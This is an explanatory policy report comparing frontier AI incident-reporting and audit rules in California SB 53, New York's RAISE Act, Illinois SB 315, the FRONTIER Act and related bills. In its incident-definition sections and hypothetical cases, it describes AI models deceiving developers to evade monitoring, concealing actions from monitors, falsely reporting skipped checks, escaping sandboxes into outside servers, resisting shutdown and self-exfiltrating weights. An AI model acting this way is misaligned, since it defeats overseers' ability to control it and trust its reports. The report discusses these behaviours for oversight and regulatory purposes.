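# Incident-reporting deadlines and mandatory independent audits for frontier AI developers

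## Who the rules cover and which laws and bills contain them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require these companies to report serious safety incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. Illinois also requires the largest of them to hire an outside auditor every year. Members of Congress have proposed federal versions of both duties, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. The general reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Several of the laws and bills also set a 24-hour deadline only for incidents that threaten death or serious injury.

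The state laws followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required a means of shutting a model down completely. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed it a year later with SB 53, which Newsom signed and which mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares nine such frameworks and finds that the more demanding bills stalled, while the ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Much of the laws' wording therefore resembles that of promises companies had already made, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed in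 May 2024.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

All three state laws and the federal bills define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication, and the threshold counts every step in training, regardless of how fast the computer runs. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

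Computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model with fewer operations. The European Union sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and CSIS notes that EU regulators can also designate a smaller model if they think it poses a systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act is much less flexible. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and have to review the thresholds every two years, taking gains in efficiency into account, but the text before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow the Under Secretary only to raise them. Bringing a smaller model under the law would take another act of Congress.

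A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above a set threshold, and most of the heavier duties apply only to these companies. The National Law Review reports that Illinois sets the threshold at more than $500 million in gross revenue, counting affiliates. California and New York use the same figure. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a full safety plan.

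The FRONTIER Act measures size differently. It looks back over 36 months and asks about spending as well as sales:

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no test | no test |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

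Each tier carries the duties of the ones below it. The spending test matters for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little. Under the state laws, such a company is not "large" until its revenue passes $500 million a year, but under the federal bill it could qualify with about $17 million a year. Conversely, a company with high revenue from another business and a modest AI budget could be large under Illinois law but not under the federal bill.

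None of these texts names a company. The National Law Review expects the Illinois thresholds to cover only a handful of developers for now. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI almost certainly exceed them. Those four and Microsoft have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate their models before release. Microsoft and Meta easily exceed the revenue threshold. The computing threshold is harder to check from outside because companies seldom publish how many operations a training run took.

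### Catastrophic risk and the frontier AI framework

These laws deal with very large harms. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the examples of a model designing a new biological weapon or directing an attack on a power grid. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but counts serious injuries along with deaths. It also requires that the harm come from a model that gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon beyond what is publicly available; that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or that escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

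The harm must also arise from a single incident. The state laws and the July bill include this condition, but the federal draft of June 2026 left it out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If criminals used a model for thousands of separate frauds, the losses could total more than $1 billion and still not meet the condition, because no single fraud came near that amount. European rules are broader. According to CSIS, they cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation.

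The FRONTIER Act requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it handles these risks. The framework must state the thresholds at which the company considers a model capable of catastrophic harm, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company protects model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output) and how it responds to a critical safety incident, the statutory term for an event a developer must report. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

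The state laws require much the same framework, and each company sets its own thresholds. An auditor who checks compliance with a framework is therefore checking whether the company kept commitments it wrote itself. The FRONTIER Act would somewhat limit companies' discretion by directing the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

### The laws and bills

Federal work on these duties began on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered research funding, teacher training and workforce programs. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this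 Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A press release from Trahan, archived by Capitol Releases, describes seven weeks of reworking between the draft and that bill.

On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a new version of that bill, but she had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would require more incident reporting than the July text. It would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with little human work, and to submit it to audit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes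 a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The same month, three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses that name for a separate proposal for a process to test AI models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes Warner's proposal in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

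| Law or bill | Who is behind it | Status in early December 2026 | Date of effect | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Senator Scott Wiener | Law; Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | New York legislature | Law; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments followed in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | National Law Review |
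| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly, with support from both parties | Law; Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 for company disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; January 1, 2028 for incident reports, audits and frameworks | National Law Review |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | Voluntary; developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act | The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025 | CSIS |
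| Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft; the sponsors split it into separate bills | None | Saxena |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with 11 cosponsors | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee | If enacted, frameworks and first compliance audits fall due a year later at the earliest | Crowell & Moring |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Section-by-section summary | None | Broadband Breakfast |
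| SAFE AI Act (House) | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Outline | None | Lau and colleagues |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives the New York start date. Of the three state reporting duties, only California's is in force in December 2026, and the Illinois law does not require any developer to be audited before 2028.

### Preemption

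Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress passes a law forbidding states to regulate a subject, states can no longer enforce their existing rules on it. The only binding American rules on frontier models are state rules, so a federal bill with a preemption clause could remove duties as well as create them.

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected trouble separating the two, since a state law on chatbots, for instance, might look like a rule about use and still force a company to change how it trains the model. Trahan's office said the draft would cover the three frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of another on watermarking. According to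 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected in a June 16 letter that technology companies would use the clause in court against state protections.

In July the sponsors narrowed the clause but removed its three-year limit. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable laws, rules for those who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill would permanently constrain the states.

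The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill's duties fall on companies that train frontier models, whereas Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. As worded, the section would prevent a state from requiring a smaller developer to report safety incidents to the state, even though the federal law would not require that developer to report them either.

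Trahan's November summary instead proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law that protects the public more than the federal one would remain in force and a weaker one would be preempted. Illinois could then keep its audit requirement for a company with high revenue and a small AI budget, which the July bill would exempt. It will often be harder to decide which law is "more protective", since a state might set a shorter deadline for a narrower list of incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would make the comparison.

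*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 panel in Washington about whether federal law should override state AI rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. His association estimates the federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposed a freeze on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," but was willing to leave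 catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

The small-firm argument seems weak against these laws, since they apply only to companies that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It is stronger against state AI laws in general, which the July bill mostly does not affect.

### Congress and the White House after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise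 Congress on its response.

The FRONTIER Act, like any other pending bill, will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the package could reach the floor as one bill in December. As of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones and had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

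President Donald Trump's administration has worked against state AI laws for the past year. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, and the bill died in the Senate. In March the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. None of these actions overrides a state law by itself, because that requires a statute or a court ruling.

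Trump has been more supportive of voluntary measures. In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". A law requiring such audits would probably need his signature, because Democrats lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. They also lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

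## What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives lists the same four in almost the same words. The main difference is that California counts two of them only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury.

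| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable without any harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without any harm |
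| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Only if the behavior shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same condition as California |

### Access to model weights

Exfiltration of a model's weights means moving a copy of them out of the developer's systems. Anyone who has the copy can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's filters and account bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy.

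In California, a theft of model weights is reportable if it results in injury to even one person, but the developer has to learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy. Suppose criminals copy a model in March and use it in October to attack a hospital network, injuring a patient. The theft becomes reportable in October at the earliest. If they instead use the model to steal $200 million, the theft of the weights is not reportable on this ground, because a financial loss is not a bodily injury.

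The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft itself, but the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness. Unauthorized access includes both an employee opening a weights file without permission and a foreign intelligence service copying the whole model. Neither text covers failed attempts.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

Like the federal FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths toward its threshold of more than 50 people. The two texts differ on cyberattacks. Both cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the FRONTIER Act also covers help with cyber weapons. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step to build malware that caused $2 billion in damage, the harm would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The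 FRONTIER Act would count the harm if the model's help was not publicly available.

Few events come close to these thresholds. The law firm Baker Botts observed in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that no incident recently disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would probably hear of such a disaster without a company's report. Reports required under this part of the definition can help them learn how a disaster happened, but give them little warning.

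### Loss of control

Neither text defines "loss of control", and the phrase could cover very different events. On a narrow reading, a developer has lost control when it can no longer stop a model or find out where it is running. A broad reading would also include a model leaving its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which developers test it, even if an engineer shuts it down a minute later. The choice matters less in California, where someone must also suffer an injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, it determines whether a developer must report a harmless escape.

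Federal agencies have since published a more precise definition. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, guidance issued in October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines a "control incident". This occurs when an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

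An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it, whereas a control incident is caused by an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. The guidance excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, such as a prompt injection (a command hidden in material the agent reads). SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act contain no such exclusion, so an outsider's hijacking of an agent could arguably count as loss of control under either one.

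The guidance is voluntary and doesn't determine how a court would read either text. Congress could still reasonably borrow its definition, since it covers agents that exceed their limits and uses the word "significant" to exclude small errors.

### Deception of the developer

California and the FRONTIER Act define this kind of incident almost identically. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lying to a customer does not meet either definition, and neither requires an injury.

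Both exclude behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and without this exclusion, they might have to report a test that worked as intended. The exclusion covers only tests with that purpose, so it would not apply if a model falsified its logs during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to apply. Neither text gives a measure, so the developer has to make the first judgment. If a coding model concealed a failed software test, one company might decide in good faith that the incident showed nothing about catastrophic risk and not report it. Another might report it, also in good faith, because it relies on monitors to catch worse behavior and considers any model willing to deceive them more dangerous.

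### Why California requires an injury

California lawmakers added the injury requirement late. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists how the bill had narrowed since the committee first approved it. One change limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee's staff attributed the changes to opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended.

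The requirement therefore looks like a political concession, and it fits poorly with the purposes the California Legislature wrote into the statute. Those include telling public authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks" and helping the government respond if models develop threatening capabilities. A developer that must wait for an injury before reporting a theft can do little for either purpose.

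New York and Illinois followed California. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the research organization METR, says New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline and requires more detailed frameworks but is "otherwise quite similar" to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, likewise describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to the California law and inspired by it.

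Judging from these descriptions, New York and Illinois probably use much the same list of events as California. The descriptions don't establish whether either state requires an injury for stolen weights and loss of control to count, which depends on the exact wording of its definition. If a state does require one, its reporting duty is as narrow as California's on those points; otherwise, it is closer to the FRONTIER Act's.

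### Dangerous capabilities

The definitions in California and the FRONTIER Act cover only incidents, which are events such as a theft or an attack. They don't cover dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen has a dangerous capability from the day its training ends, even if it is never released.

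The EU Code of Practice also deals with incidents, but it sorts them mainly by the harm they do. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that sign the Code agree to report these "serious incidents":

- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights
- the death of a person
- serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

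A single death qualifies under the Code, and so does a serious violation of rights that injures nobody. The Code therefore covers many harms far below the American catastrophe threshold. But deception of the developer is not a listed category, so a company would have to report a model that misleads its monitors only if the model caused one of the listed harms or breaches.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June bill in the U.S. House from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also covers capabilities. It uses the term "reportable activity" and sets no fixed computing threshold. It would apply to models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as posing significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown, gain unauthorized access to systems or copy its own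 weights out. They would also have to report thefts of weights and attempted thefts with a credible prospect of success.

Three of the bill's categories concern what a model can do:

- help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons for people who could not otherwise build them, at a similarly serious level
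- a demonstrated ability, without prompting, to speed up or automate AI research, where the developer believes this could have serious security implications

A government that learns of a capability before anyone misuses it has more time to prepare. But the bill starts its reporting period when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", and a capability has no clear date of occurrence because it emerges during training and testing may reveal it gradually. The cyber category could also apply to most new frontier models, since models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, as Ziosi notes. A developer might have to file essentially the same report for each new version unless the Secretary's regulations set a high threshold. Moran's bill directs the Secretary to minimize ambiguity, duplication and undue burden.

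SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require developers to report capabilities separately from incidents. Large frontier developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the authority a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These documents suit slow changes better than incident reports do. But if a company discovers a serious capability in an unreleased model just after sending its summary, the authority might not hear of it for months.

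### Near misses and other extensions

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to Hoefer, the October federal guidance covers events that were not control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can voluntarily share these events with the agencies.

Moran's bill would require developers to report some near misses. It covers cases in which a listed incident or harm was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but was averted only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives a third party's conduct and a user's lack of ability or intent as examples. The near-miss clause would apply if a model supplied weapons instructions that the user was unable to follow, but not if the company's filter blocked the request, because then the safeguard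 would have worked.

This rule keeps the number of reports down, since a popular model's filters may block dangerous requests constantly. It also leaves out some useful warnings. If a model gets past two of a company's three layers of protection before the third stops it, the near-miss clause doesn't apply, because the company's own safeguards prevented the harm. Yet the failure of those two layers is what other developers would most want to know about. The attempt might still be reportable under the bill's separate category for evading oversight.

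Under the July FRONTIER Act, some events that people would call near misses already count as incidents, because the bill has dropped the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. A failed theft or a user's failed attempt to build a weapon still doesn't count. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan's November rewrite would expand incident reporting. Requiring reports of near misses is one way to do this, and there are at least two others.

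One option is to cover incidents that affect critical infrastructure, as the EU Code does. Suppose a person uses a model to shut down a city's power supply, causing $300 million in damage but no injuries. The July text would not require a report, because nobody has stolen the weights, the model has followed its user's instructions without deceiving its developer, and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophe. An infrastructure category would close this gap, although lawmakers would need to decide how serious a disruption must be to require a report.

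The other option is to cover incidents that a developer should have known about. The July text applies once a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that has read the evidence of a break-in therefore can't avoid its duty by refusing to conclude that one happened. But a company that never examines its logs may not learn the facts at all. A "should have known" standard would hold it responsible for failing to look, and would in effect require companies to monitor their models. However, incidents often look obvious in hindsight, so regulators would have to say in advance how much monitoring is reasonable. Otherwise, companies might report every unexplained log entry to protect themselves.

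### Four invented cases

The following hypothetical cases show where the definitions differ. In all of them, the model and its developer fall within each law or bill.

1. **Stolen weights.** A thief copies a frontier model's weights. Nobody knows of any misuse.
2. **An outside server.** During a test of its hacking skills, an agent leaves the practice network and enters another company's server. It harms nobody, and engineers stop it.
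3. **A hidden action.** Employees are using a model for ordinary work inside the company. The model conceals some of its actions from an automated monitor.
4. **A weapons request.** A model gives a user detailed help with a biological weapon that goes beyond what is publicly available. Police arrest the user before he makes anything.

| Case | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU Code | Moran's bill |
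|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No: no death or injury | Yes: exfiltration is enough | Yes: a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes: theft is enough |
| An outside server | No: no death or injury | Probably, if a court reads "loss of control" broadly | Only if the intrusion is a serious breach | Probably: the agent gained unauthorized access |
| A hidden action | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Probably not: none of the listed harms has occurred | Yes, if the model was trying to deceive its operators or evade oversight |
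| A weapons request | No: no harm has materialized | No: no harm has materialized | No: none of the listed harms has occurred | Probably: a dangerous capability, and a near miss that police prevented |

New York and Illinois would treat the stolen weights and the outside server as California does if they require an injury, and as the FRONTIER Act does if they don't. The other two cases don't depend on an injury requirement, so a state that otherwise copied California's definitions would treat them as California does.

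In the server case, the developer might argue that the agent was taking a hacking test and that test behavior is exempt. The exemption in the FRONTIER Act wouldn't help, because it applies only to deception of the developer. Moran's bill has a wider exemption, but the behavior must come solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model must not be in production use, and the behavior must not indicate what the model would do once deployed. The evaluators designed this test to make the agent attack a practice network, not a stranger. The developer's better argument under the FRONTIER Act is that its engineers stopped the agent and so never lost control. Under the federal guidance, the event would be a control incident, but reporting it would be voluntary.

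Whether a hidden action counts as a critical safety incident depends heavily on what the model hid. If the model skipped a tedious check and reported that it had done the work, the developer could reasonably find that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. That finding would be much harder to defend if the model had copied passwords that would give it access to other systems.

Only Moran's definition covers the weapons request, even though that request is probably the most alarming of the four cases. The model has shown that it can help with a mass-casualty weapon, its safeguards have failed, and only the police prevented an attack. Investigators might tell the developer about it, but neither California law nor the July FRONTIER Act would require the developer to file an incident report.

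### How broad the definition should be

Supporters of a broad definition argue that serious accidents are too rare to learn from and that smaller failures show where the next one may come from. Hoefer applies this argument to near misses, which can reveal a weakness that recurs many times before it causes damage. Collected reports could also show which safeguards catch these failures and which alarming behaviors seldom lead to harm. Hoefer cites the think tank GovAI, which recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly.

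The case for a narrower definition is that officials may overlook an important report if every unauthorized opening of a weights file and every brief sandbox escape generates one. Companies would also spend time documenting trivial events while their engineers were trying to contain serious ones. Ziosi writes that California, as it carries out its law, still has to decide how to sort incident information and how to ensure that the government receives enough of it on serious incidents.

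California's definition seems too narrow. Two of its four categories require an injury and a third requires a catastrophe, so an authority would learn of most failures only after the damage was done. The fourth category, deception, requires neither, but developers decide for themselves whether the behavior raises catastrophic risk. A broader definition would let officials learn from thefts that might otherwise go unreported, and they could set aside any reports they didn't need.

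That argument doesn't justify a separate report for every event. Stolen weights and an agent's intrusion into another company's systems are serious enough to warrant individual reports even when nobody is harmed. Developers could count minor near misses and include the totals in the periodic risk summaries that SB 53 already requires of the largest companies. Officials could then see whether near misses were becoming more common without opening a file on each one.

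## What a 24-hour deadline requires, and when the clock starts

In the laws and bills in the table below, a 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, not to every critical safety incident.

| Law or bill | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |
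| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Moran's bill | 7 days at most; a faster deadline, which the Secretary of Commerce would set, for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |
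| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The California deadlines appear in the reporting section of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. METR gives the New York figure. The EU Code allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), set the same deadlines as California, 15 days with a 24-hour exception. Seven weeks later the sponsors cut the 15 days to 72 hours, but they also changed the list of incidents. The June draft would have counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which could include a filter that let one dangerous answer through. The July text replaced that category with two narrower ones, harm from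 a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer. Developers would therefore have less time to report incidents, but probably far fewer to report.

A company that operates nationwide has to plan for the shortest deadline that applies to it. From January 2027, a developer will have to report an incident that qualifies in both New York and California to New York within three days, so it will gain little from California's longer 15-day deadline. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A 72-hour federal rule could meet that condition.

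The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty could begin sooner than its other duties. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident-reporting system. The 24-hour notice goes to a law enforcement agency and doesn't depend on that system, so it could arguably apply from the day of enactment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, says the incident-reporting duty would apply from the day a company crosses the computing threshold.

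### Proposals since September 2026

Officials and lawmakers have called for faster reporting since September, but no known proposal from that period sets a 24-hour deadline for all critical safety incidents.

The White House came closest in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should alert federal officials. "Immediately" could mean less than 24 hours, but the statement is not a statute, and a company would have trouble knowing when it was late.

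California may shorten its own 15-day deadline. Governor Newsom convened a panel of four experts after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies. The panel recommended a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state published the recommendations on November 16, but they have no force unless the legislature adopts them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can start introducing bills on December 7.

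In the House, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced in November that the bill would make incident reporting mandatory. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no deadline, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, but Lau and colleagues mention no change to the 72-hour deadline in their account of it. Either bill could still end up with a shorter deadline.

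### Four possible starting points

A deadline in hours means little until a law sets when the clock starts. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months, according to Hoefer. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 24-hour deadline that started at discovery would have brought the notice forward by days at most.

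Lawmakers can start the clock at any of these moments:

- when the event happens
- when the developer actually knows about it
- when the developer has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe it happened
- when the developer should have known about it, had it monitored its systems properly

Starting the clock at the event gives outsiders a fixed date to check, but a developer could miss the deadline before it could have known that anything was wrong. California and the federal texts therefore all start the clock based on what the developer knows or believes. None of them uses a "should have known" standard.

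Under SB 53 and the June draft, the clock starts when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, but their reporting sections don't define "discovers." Suppose an engineer sees on Saturday that an agent has broken out of its test, but the company's lawyers don't conclude until Monday that the event meets the legal definition. The company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident on Monday, and the state could answer that the company discovered the incident on Saturday and only classified it later. The state seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a company could extend any deadline by delaying its legal review.

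The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives largely settles this. Its 72 hours run from the time a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, whether or not the developer actually holds that belief. Moran's bill starts its seven days when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. That wording is a little more lenient, since a company could say it read the evidence and honestly didn't believe it.

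All of these tests depend on what "the developer" knows, and a developer is a company with hundreds or thousands of employees. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn through their work, so an engineer who confirms a breakout on Saturday morning can start the clock before any manager hears about it.

Automated monitoring is harder to classify. Developers use software, and increasingly other AI models, to watch what their agents do. If a monitoring model writes an accurate summary of a breakout at 22:00 and nobody opens it until morning, the company has the facts in its files, but no employee knows them. The July text leaves that case open. A regulation could settle it by treating an alert as read after a fixed number of hours, which would give companies a strong reason to staff their monitoring overnight.

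### A worked example

Suppose that at 22:00 on Friday, the first of the month, an automated alert warns that an agent may have left its test environment. At 09:00 on Saturday, an engineer confirms that the agent reached another company's server. At 14:00 on Monday, the developer's lawyers decide that the event is reportable.

| Clock starts | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
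| Alert, Friday 1st, 22:00 | Saturday 2nd, 22:00 | Monday 4th, 22:00 | Friday 8th, 22:00 | Saturday 16th, 22:00 |
| Engineer confirms, Saturday 2nd, 09:00 | Sunday 3rd, 09:00 | Tuesday 5th, 09:00 | Saturday 9th, 09:00 | Sunday 17th, 09:00 |
| Lawyers decide, Monday 4th, 14:00 | Tuesday 5th, 14:00 | Thursday 7th, 14:00 | Monday 11th, 14:00 | Tuesday 19th, 14:00 |

The table treats a day as 24 hours. A regulator might instead let the developer file until midnight on the last day, which would add a few hours to the two right-hand columns.

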